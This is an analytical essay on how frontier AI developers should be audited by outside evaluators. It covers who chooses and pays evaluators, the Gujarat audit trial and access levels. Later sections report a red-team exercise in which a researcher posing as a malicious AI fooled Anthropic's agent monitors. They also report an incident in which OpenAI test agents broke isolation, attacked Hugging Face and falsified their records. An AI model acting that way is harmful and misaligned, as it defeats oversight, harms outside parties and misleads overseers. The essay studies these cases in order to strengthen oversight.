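For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require developers above set thresholds to join the industry body. Thomas would make the Frontier Model Forum that body. It is a voluntary association to which all the major frontier developers except xAI already belong. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors, and could lend staff to help write the audit rules.

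Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to submit the results of further tests before release. If it released the model without submitting them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. The supervising agency could go to court itself if the Forum did nothing.

This design makes good use of what developers know, and the law would let them agree on common rules without breaking competition law. Thomas expects compulsory membership to end the race to the bottom.

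Whether the body would adopt a strict rule depends on how much the companies themselves stand to lose in a disaster. In the two-company example, both companies would vote for the rule under the original figures. If they stood to lose much less, both would vote against it, however much the public stood to lose. In that case, only the independent directors or the agency could make the body adopt it.

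Independent directors may be hard to find. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen member companies. If each had a board seat and independent directors held a majority, as at FINRA, the board would need at least 13 independent directors, some with a good understanding of frontier AI. Thomas accepts that so few members would concentrate power, and wants strong protection for whistleblowers. He also thinks a dozen companies would be easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000 members, among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide.

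### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. The government would set the required results and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to choose and pay a regulator but could switch to another. The regulators would write and enforce their own rules, and compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expected them to invent new ways to regulate, including ways that use AI.

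The FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers borrows from the idea of a regulatory market, but a pure regulatory market would leave much more to the private regulators. The government would judge them by their clients' outcomes.

Judging regulators by their clients' accidents works well where accidents are common enough to count. A city could compare lift inspectors by the number of accidents in the buildings each had passed. AI catastrophes should be much rarer. Suppose one regulator's clients together have a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year and another's have a 5 per cent chance. After five years, the first regulator has about a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the second has about a 77 per cent chance. The government would therefore learn little from five years without a disaster.

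The government could count smaller incidents or test some of the models itself. Thomas objects that government tests would duplicate the regulators' work. They would duplicate some of it, but the government would only need to repeat enough to make carelessness risky for the regulators.

### Choosing between a strict and a lenient evaluator

When developers choose their evaluators, competition can reward leniency as well as skill. Suppose a developer needs a favourable report on a model and can get one from either of two licensed evaluators. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

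| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 10 | 5 |
| Sales lost through delay | 60 | 0 |
| Chance of a serious incident afterwards | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Developer's expected loss, at 500 per incident | 5 | 25 |
| Total cost to the developer | 75 | 30 |

The developer saves 45 by choosing the lenient evaluator. If an incident would cost the public 10,000, that choice raises the public's expected loss from 100 to 500. This can happen without anyone being corrupt, since the developer may sincerely think the strict evaluator is slow and fussy.

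Scholl thinks something similar helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency wouldn't give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The agencies had government certification, much as licensed AI evaluators would. But penalties took about a decade to arrive and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost business at once.

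King expects reputation to keep AI evaluators honest, because no developer wants an evaluator that is slow, incompetent or expensive. In the example, though, the lenient evaluator is both faster and cheaper, and the developer may not mind that it misses things. King also relies on the Commerce Department to take licences away from evaluators that do biased or shoddy work. This safeguard is much stronger if the department discovers the bad work before an accident reveals it.

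Suppose the agency repeats one assessment in five and always finds what the lenient evaluator missed. The developer then has to withdraw the model and fix it, at a cost of 300. This raises the average cost of using the lenient evaluator by 60, to 90, so the strict evaluator is cheaper at 75. Repeating one assessment in ten would add only 30, for a total of 60, and the lenient evaluator would still be cheaper.

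An agency may hesitate to remove a bad evaluator if few others could take over its clients. Governments have avoided closing large accounting firms partly for this reason, according to Scholl, and the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. A government could assign evaluators itself, as California is considering, rather than let developers choose them.

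AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge how dangerous a developer is. An insurer that charged a careless developer a low premium would pay for the mistake. But Thomas points out that insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. Even in the nuclear industry, the entire private insurance pool offers policies of only $500 million.

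### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball proposes making certification voluntary. Under his plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies, and a developer can ask one of them to certify it. The body writes its own standards and audits the developer once a year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour, so people harmed by someone's misuse of its models can't sue it for damages under tort law.

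The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if a model escaped during internal use and caused harm. The private body can also withdraw it from a developer that breaks the rules.

Few developers would volunteer without a reward, which is now a problem for California's SB 813. Ball thinks developers would value the safe harbour because a jury could otherwise hold them responsible for almost anything people do with AI. He compares AI with the telephone network, whose operators don't have to compensate the victims of every fraud committed by phone. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train a model to refuse a dangerous request, while a telephone company can't do much about what callers say.

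The protection that attracts developers also makes them less worried about accidents. In the example, an incident costs the developer 500. Suppose 300 of that is compensation that the safe harbour would remove. The incident would then cost the developer 200, so the strict evaluator would save it 8 in expected losses instead of 20. The lenient evaluator's advantage would grow from 45 to 57.

Ball's answer is that if the commission finds a private body negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, and all the body's clients then lose their protection. A careful company would therefore want to avoid a lenient body, even if the company's own models were safe.

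How well this works depends on how many clients each body has. Suppose each client faces the risks in the table independently and the commission revokes a body's licence after any serious incident, which is harsher than Ball proposes. If each body has ten clients, the lenient one has a 40 per cent chance of losing its licence within the year and the strict one has just under 10 per cent. The threat then outweighs the saving of 57 if the protection is worth more than about 186 to the developer. If each body has only one client, the chances fall to 5 and 1 per cent, and the protection would have to be worth more than 1,425.

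This supports Thomas's objection that the collective penalty would be weak for the small bodies that Ball's plan also allows for specialized kinds of AI. Requiring each body to have a minimum number of clients would help.

A certificate may also imply more safety than the tests can establish. The AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the safe harbour to incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage. That seems wise, because developers could still be sued for the larger disasters that frontier laws are mainly meant to prevent.

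### Capture and barriers to entry

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned in September that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. The Center, a Washington civil liberties group, pointed to New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper also warned about capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

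Regulatory capture can affect evaluators as well as officials. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it as industry making regulation serve private ends at the public's expense. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at four times his salary by the company he is assessing. Bak-Coleman found that AEF-1's employment check misses such pending offers, as well as recent jobs and past consulting. The rules require an evaluator to disclose if it is partly owned by a developer's competitor, but they don't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. An evaluator's donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

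A regulatory moat is a rule that protects established companies by making it harder for others to compete. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile commentary, applies the term to mandatory audits by government-approved bodies. Amuse on X worries more about a shortage of assessors. If only three firms were qualified and each appointment took nine months, a new developer could run out of money while it waited.

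Those who favour licensed verifiers have several replies. King points out that the FRONTIER Act would require a licensed verifier only for the very largest developers. Thomas prefers an industry body, but adds that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance costs would not keep many competitors out. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the Act would create demand for verification and so attract more people to the field. Insurers might follow once they had evidence from someone other than the developer.

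The reply about cost is persuasive for the largest developers, because outside assessment, at the earlier estimate of $8 million a year, would be a tiny share of their AI spending.

The argument is less persuasive for evaluators. If a licence requires expensive security and a large legal department, big consulting firms could obtain one more easily than the small specialists that do much of the best testing. More demand would help only if new evaluators could afford to qualify.

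Thomas replies that every system of regulation faces the problem of capture, including the present one. He's right that developers already have a lot of influence, since they choose which evaluators to admit and on what terms. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to have strict rules on conflicts of interest, but not to leave evaluation voluntary. The Center is also concerned that industry proposals mostly cover catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, a problem that licensing alone would not fix.

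### What accreditation rules could require

An agency could test applicants by giving them a model with planted weaknesses and checking how many they found. It could also issue separate licences for different kinds of work, because a team that is excellent at testing a model's hacking skills may know little about virology or about how to audit a company's management. If an evaluator's two best people left, it would have to show that it could still do the job.

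Independence rules have to allow for the fact that many of the people who understand frontier AI have worked for its developers. Ball suggests that evaluators' staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, that people who recently worked in the industry should stay off evaluators' boards, and that a law could cap the proportion of staff with an industry background. Bak-Coleman's criticisms suggest some additions:

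- Staff should disclose past consulting and current job offers, and take no part in assessing a company that is trying to hire them.
- No AI developer should control an organization that assesses a competitor.
- Evaluators should disclose their major donors' investments in AI companies.

These rules wouldn't remove the conflict of interest when a developer pays its evaluator. They also wouldn't stop an evaluator from softening a report to get invited back, so accreditation works better alongside a legal right of access.

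Evaluators also need good security, because they may hold trade secrets or instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarizes work by Carly Tryens, who argues that current rules require secure audits but provide little guidance on how to achieve them. She favours secure enclaves, protected computing environments where auditors can analyse sensitive material without taking a copy. An agency could let small evaluators share an enclave so that they don't each have to build one.

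A licence should expire after a few years, and the agency should check some of the evaluator's work in the meantime. It should choose which assessments to check at random and without warning, or evaluators could save their best work for those assessments. If the FRONTIER Act covered five very large developers and each received two reports a year, the agency would have to repeat only two of the ten assessments each year to reach the one-in-five rate that changed the developer's choice in the example. CAISI would be a natural choice for this work, and King wants Congress to invest heavily in its technical staff.

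The agency could remove an evaluator for reasons such as hiding a conflict of interest, ignoring a developer's violations, misleading the agency, a serious security failure, or repeatedly missing problems that the agency's own tests find. An honest evaluator will sometimes miss something, so one missed problem shouldn't be enough. For lesser failures the agency could use fines, suspensions or bans on individuals, as FINRA does. These penalties would let it act against a bad evaluator even when there were too few others to replace it. If the agency withdrew a licence, the evaluator's clients would need a short period to find another, and the agency could assess the riskiest models itself in the meantime.

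## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Accreditation can keep incompetent evaluators out of the market, but a developer that picks its own evaluator can still choose the most lenient accredited one. Most current rules, including the White House accord and the Illinois law, leave the choice to the developer, though Illinois bars the developer and evaluator from having a financial interest in each other.

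Being chosen and paid by a developer can affect even an honest evaluator's work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator earns $20 million a year, including $6 million from one developer. It has a 90 per cent chance of keeping that client after a mild report but a 50 per cent chance after a harsh one, so the harsh report costs it $2.4 million on average. Its managers may ask for stronger evidence before criticizing this client than before clearing it, while sincerely thinking they are being fair.

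Competition from lenient evaluators adds to the pressure. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, argues that a credible audit market would keep auditors who do the work properly from being undercut.

Refusing payment from developers removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that its free use of their products and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, NPR reports. It also works in a research centre that houses some AI company staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator in or hires one. So who chooses the evaluator matters even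 when the developer pays nothing.

### A trial with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

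The court had tried to prevent some of these problems by requiring audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and letting the regulator decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. Even so, by 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

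Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants into the new system at random and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
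- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

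Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants in the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

#### What happened to the reports

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, they reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as just inside the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the engineers' readings, perhaps because a reading just inside the limit attracts less attention than a very low one.

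The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to be explained only by the new system attracting more honest firms.

Earlier researchers argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests are psychologically unable to stay impartial. The trial suggests that better incentives can remove much of the bias, whatever its source.

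#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

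The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, says plants cut air and water pollutants by 28 per cent. That makes the result for air sound firmer than it does in the paper.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed either, because most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator usually reserved closure warnings and power cuts for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly over it had little to fear from an honest audit. The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, though they left out some of the cost of reducing pollution.

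#### Which part of the system worked?

The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat checks, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one alone.

The accuracy bonus probably helped. When it began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system, with no similar rise in the old one. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else could have changed that year. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately after one of their plants had received a surprise visit.

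The four parts also depend on each other. A higher fee without checks could make fake audits more profitable, and if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. A legislator who copied only the central payment fund would be adopting something the trial never tested on its own.

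Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors since March 2015 so that neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed cost. 3ie, which supported the trial, reports that the revised rules cite the trial's findings. J-PAL's summary gives no figures on the accuracy of audits since then. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could weaken over time if, for example, the engineers who do the checks colluded with the auditors.

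### How much carries over to AI

The 80 per cent figure from Gujarat does not apply to AI evaluators. Many of the auditors there were inventing data, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. Evaluators who depend on developers are more likely to choose a narrow test or soften a conclusion than to invent data. These problems are harder to detect and might respond differently to the same reforms.

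Repeat checks would also be harder to interpret. Two engineers who sample the same chimney a few days apart should usually get similar readings, but two teams that try to defeat a model's safeguards may get very different results because one had a better idea. If a regulator paid evaluators bonuses when their results matched those of a repeat check, evaluators would have a reason to run only standard tests.

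Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the authority secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could have a developer plant a weakness in the version of a model given to an evaluator. An evaluator that missed it would at least have to explain why.

Random assignment gives less protection when there are few evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen AI evaluation organizations worldwide, and only some of them can test for any given risk. If only three could test for biological risks, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of guessing its next evaluator. It could also try to win over all three with consulting contracts or job offers. Random assignment would still stop the developer from rejecting a strict evaluator, but the law would also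 have to limit other business between developers and evaluators.

A small market might make evaluators more honest, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this but add that reporting in American audit and rating markets has not stayed reliable without oversight, even though those markets are very concentrated. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning a client's business takes a long time. Longer assignments seem right for frontier AI, since METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to examine a single claim.

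### What went wrong with credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Inquiries into two American disasters found conflicts of this kind at firms far more sophisticated than Gujarat's auditors.

Lenient credit ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that the rating agency Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and Moody's drive for market share. It also blamed flawed computer models, which changing who paid would not have fixed, as well as too few staff and weak public oversight.

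Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help isolate the effect of the conflict of interest. In one, a rating agency's surveillance team, which monitored ratings after issue, judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake with the company being rated.

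The second disaster involved two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, lets some Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

In September 2020 a House of Representatives committee concluded that this system of delegation had created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight. In a simulator test years earlier, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of such employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

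The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, so moving the evaluators onto the government's payroll would not have fully solved the problem. A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary had reached a milder conclusion that January and supported delegation as a way to certify aircraft.

The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are not the developers' employees, so they are more independent than Boeing's representatives were. But they depend on the company they are examining for desks, computers and information. A duty to report serious findings directly to a regulator would better protect them.

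### Four ways to arrange the choice and the money

#### Direct contracts with rules on independence

The simplest arrangement lets developers hire their own evaluators but restricts the relationship between them. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell. Enron shows why limits on other services matter. According to Tech Policy Press, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

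A contract can also require payment in advance, so that the developer can't withhold the fee over a finding it dislikes. New York's attorney general obtained a similar promise from credit-rating agencies in 2008. But the evaluator in the earlier example could follow all these rules and still expect to lose $2.4 million by writing a harsh report, because the developer could hire someone else next year.

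A cap on income from any one client would reduce that loss. If the cap were 10 per cent, the contract could be worth at most $2 million and the harsh report would cost $800,000 on average. But an evaluator whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal amounts would get 20 per cent of its income from each, so it would have to find other work to meet the cap. Brundage and colleagues note that this is easier for a firm with clients outside frontier AI, so a low cap could favour large consulting firms over specialists.

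#### Mandatory rotation

Under mandatory rotation, a developer must change evaluators after a fixed period. An evaluator in its last year has no renewal to lose, and its successor may expose anything it missed.

Rotation did not fix Gujarat's old system, which required auditors to leave a plant after three years. The plant also chose the next auditor, so a firm with a reputation for leniency could replace each client it lost. The same could happen among a handful of AI developers. Each change would also take time, because the new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems. Rotation seems more useful alongside independent selection than in place of it.

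#### Assignment by the regulator

If the regulator assigns the evaluator, the developer can't shop for a lenient one. The developer could still pay, as Gujarat's plants now do, but the regulator would have to set a fee in advance that was high enough to cover the work. Otherwise the developer could bargain over the fee, or an underpaid evaluator could do less thorough work.

This arrangement transfers power to officials, who might favour politically friendly evaluators or avoid assigning one that had embarrassed the government. Choosing randomly among the evaluators qualified for each kind of test would limit that power. A developer should be able to object to an evaluator for stated reasons, such as the evaluator's ties to a competitor, but not just because the evaluator is strict.

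#### A pooled levy

Developers could instead pay into a common fund that an intermediary uses to commission evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be financially independent without burdening taxpayers. They treat collecting the money separately from three later decisions: how to allocate it, which evaluators qualify, and how to pay them.

Five developers would contribute about $20 million a year in total, using the earlier estimate of about $4 million each in outside fees. If each developer paid per assessment, it would have a reason to argue against extra tests. Charging each developer a share of its revenue would avoid this, but a very large company would then help pay for its smaller rivals' evaluations and would probably complain.

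The Gujarat study provides little evidence about how to run such a levy, because the researchers raised the money for their central pool themselves. An intermediary with a permanent budget could favour the evaluators it already knew, and developers on its board could press it to avoid difficult work. The intermediary would need published criteria for its awards and a board that the contributors didn't control.

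Paying evaluators from a pooled fund does not remove the conflict of interest if developers still choose who gets the money. An evaluator would know that a harsh report might lose it the next assignment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What an evaluator risks by writing a harsh report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with independence rules | Developer | Developer | The next contract |
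| Mandatory rotation | Developer, which must change its choice every few years | Developer | The rest of its term, and work from other developers |
| Assignment by the regulator | Regulator, perhaps by random draw | Developer, at a fixed fee | Little from the developer, but possibly the regulator's favour |
| Pooled levy | Intermediary | All developers, through the fund | Little from the developer, but possibly future awards from the intermediary |

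### A blueprint that combines chosen and assigned evaluators

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that Brad Carson leads, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that combines several of these arrangements. It covers developers that have begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would need outside examinations in five areas: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act beyond human control.

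The plan has three phases. An area could move to the next phase only after a designated official, such as the Commerce Secretary, certified that there were enough accredited private evaluators.

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. The government and one private evaluator, which the developer chooses, both examine the developer.
3. Two private evaluators examine the developer in each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

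ARI starts with the government because it sees no healthy private market for evaluation yet. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Illinois law, which requires an audit from a profession that the column says does not exist. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI insists that the government keep the power to act if private evaluators fail.

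Even in the third phase, the government would conduct some of the examinations in every area. It alone would judge whether a developer's safety framework meets federal standards, and private evaluators would judge only whether the developer follows the framework.

Developers would pay evaluators through a fund that the regulator runs. ARI would also cap the share of an evaluator's revenue that could come from one developer, though it doesn't give a figure. It would rotate both private evaluators and government teams, and restrict moves between evaluators and developers.

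Suppose the developer chooses one evaluator, which finds a serious violation 40 per cent of the time, and the government assigns a second, which finds it 80 per cent of the time. Alone, the developer's evaluator would miss the violation in 60 per cent of cases and the government's in 20 per cent. If their chances of finding it are independent, both would miss it in only 12 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the government's evaluator, since adding the developer's lowers the chance of a miss only from 20 to 12 per cent, and would lower it less if both relied on the same documents and tests.

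But the regulator could also learn about the evaluators by comparing their two reports. A marked difference between the findings would prompt a review and possibly a further examination, and an evaluator that had judged in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The chosen evaluator would therefore have a reason to be careful, since it couldn't know whether the other would find what it left out.

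Evaluators might try to avoid a review by agreeing with each other. They should therefore submit their findings before seeing each other's reports. The regulator should not treat every difference as misconduct, because one team may have found something the other missed.

The fund would do little to make the developer's chosen evaluator independent, because that evaluator could still get more work by pleasing the developer. ARI evidently relies on the assigned evaluator, the government's own examinations and rotation to limit this problem. A simpler version would let the government assign both evaluators. ARI doesn't explain why the developer should choose one of them, though one possible reason is that the developer might choose an evaluator that already understood its systems.

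The plan would need a lot of people, because examining five developers in five areas, with two evaluators for each area, would mean 50 examinations every cycle. Some evaluators could do several, but the revenue cap and rotation would limit how many they could do for one developer. The market may never grow large enough for the third phase, and ARI has designed the plan so that the government could continue without that phase.

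ARI would also make private evaluators more legally liable as the government relied on them more. Evaluators could have limited protection from lawsuits while officials examined the same area, but would lose it once the evaluators' examinations became the main check. They could then be sued for negligence if they missed something they should have found. That might make them more careful, but it could also drive away small evaluators that couldn't buy insurance.

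## What does a serious evaluation need, and can evaluators supply it?

Even an independent evaluator will do poor work if it sees too little of the company or has too few people and too little time. Most laws and bills are vague about how much access, staff and time an evaluation needs. Illinois entitles an auditor to the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the European Code's usual benchmark for time is twenty business days.

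### What evaluators have to see

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, meaning they could send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer would. Gray-box access also lets evaluators examine some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access lets them examine all of them, including the weights.

An evaluator can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company. The company may use a riskier model internally, or loosen a filter soon after the test. A model that behaves well in a chat may cause harm when someone connects it to other software and leaves it to work for days. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors. To avoid them, an evaluator needs incident reports, records of release decisions, an account of how the company uses its chips, and interviews with staff.

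An evaluator working inside a company can find weaknesses that an outsider with a customer account can't. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a malicious AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher needed only modest effort to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. But the software would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This suggests that current models would have a much harder time beating it, because they do most of their hard thinking in writing.

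Giving evaluators deep access also risks leaks. To reduce that risk, a developer can lend evaluators monitored laptops, make them work at its offices, or run the tests in a secure enclave. The tests also have to be kept secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and UK AISI to try enclaves that protect both sides, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

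Some evaluators may also need security clearance, because a test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may contain sensitive information. Export controls can stop foreign staff from seeing some of that information.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

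| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, a small team tests one system through black-box access. It can try several versions, switch the safety filters on and off, and read the model's written reasoning. It sees a few internal documents and interviews key staff. The team could conclude, for example, that it found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it takes most of the company's statements on trust and would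 probably not discover a second, undisclosed model if the company had one.

Level 2 evaluators rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview people in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They could conclude that the company reported its tests accurately and followed its own procedure for releasing a model. They should notice carelessness or selective reporting in the areas they sample, but they could still miss a determined fraud.

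At level 3, evaluators have access to everything in the company. They stay for years, see major decisions as the company makes them, and are paid by someone else. They could confirm that the company had disclosed every training run above an agreed size, but this requires a reliable record of what the company's chips have been doing, which is technically hard to produce. They could still miss a very sophisticated deception, such as one that corrupted their monitoring equipment.

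Level 4 evaluators assume that the company is trying to cheat. They would use tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and, where possible, several teams working independently of each other. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word. These methods would let evaluators check whether a developer had kept to a restriction, even if it had tried hard to get round it.

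The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the companies closest to the leading edge. An Illinois audit might not even reach level 1, because the auditor doesn't have to run a model. METR's eleven-week review inside Anthropic came close to level 2 in length and access, but it covered only one claim.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

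In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

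The evaluators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test had encouraged them. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The report therefore explains the attack in great detail, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether OpenAI has done enough to prevent another.

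#### The missing transcripts

OpenAI let the investigators read the agents' raw reasoning and question nine of its researchers. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

The original plan was for a two-day visit, during which OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators later took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI invited them back twice and in mid-August supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

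The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. The falsifications they found were small experiments, but a report written after the planned two days would have missed them. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra data. An evaluator at a less cooperative company would need a legal right to ask for such data.

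#### The computing bill

Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, so the investigators used AI agents to read them. They estimate that this used about $400,000 in OpenAI model credits, which the company provided free. At the earlier guess of $500,000 for a year of an evaluator's time, the three investigators' 18 working days at OpenAI would have cost about $40,000, a tenth as much as the computing.

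If four outside projects a year each needed $400,000 of computing, the earlier estimate of $8 million per developer would rise to $9.6 million. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than the list price, but a small evaluator that had to buy them might not be able to afford such an investigation.

#### An analyst from among the suspects

The AI agents that analysed the transcripts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 per cent of the agents that took part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch the model lying to them, but couldn't rule out that it had.

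They did find more ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model's analysis also tended to reflect the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, so it may have made the attackers look better than they were. The analysis ran to more than a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them by hand. Without the model, the work would have taken them far longer than the time they had.

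Another developer's model could repeat part of the analysis as a check, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. The evaluator could avoid this by running an openly available model on secure computers, though the analysis might be worse.

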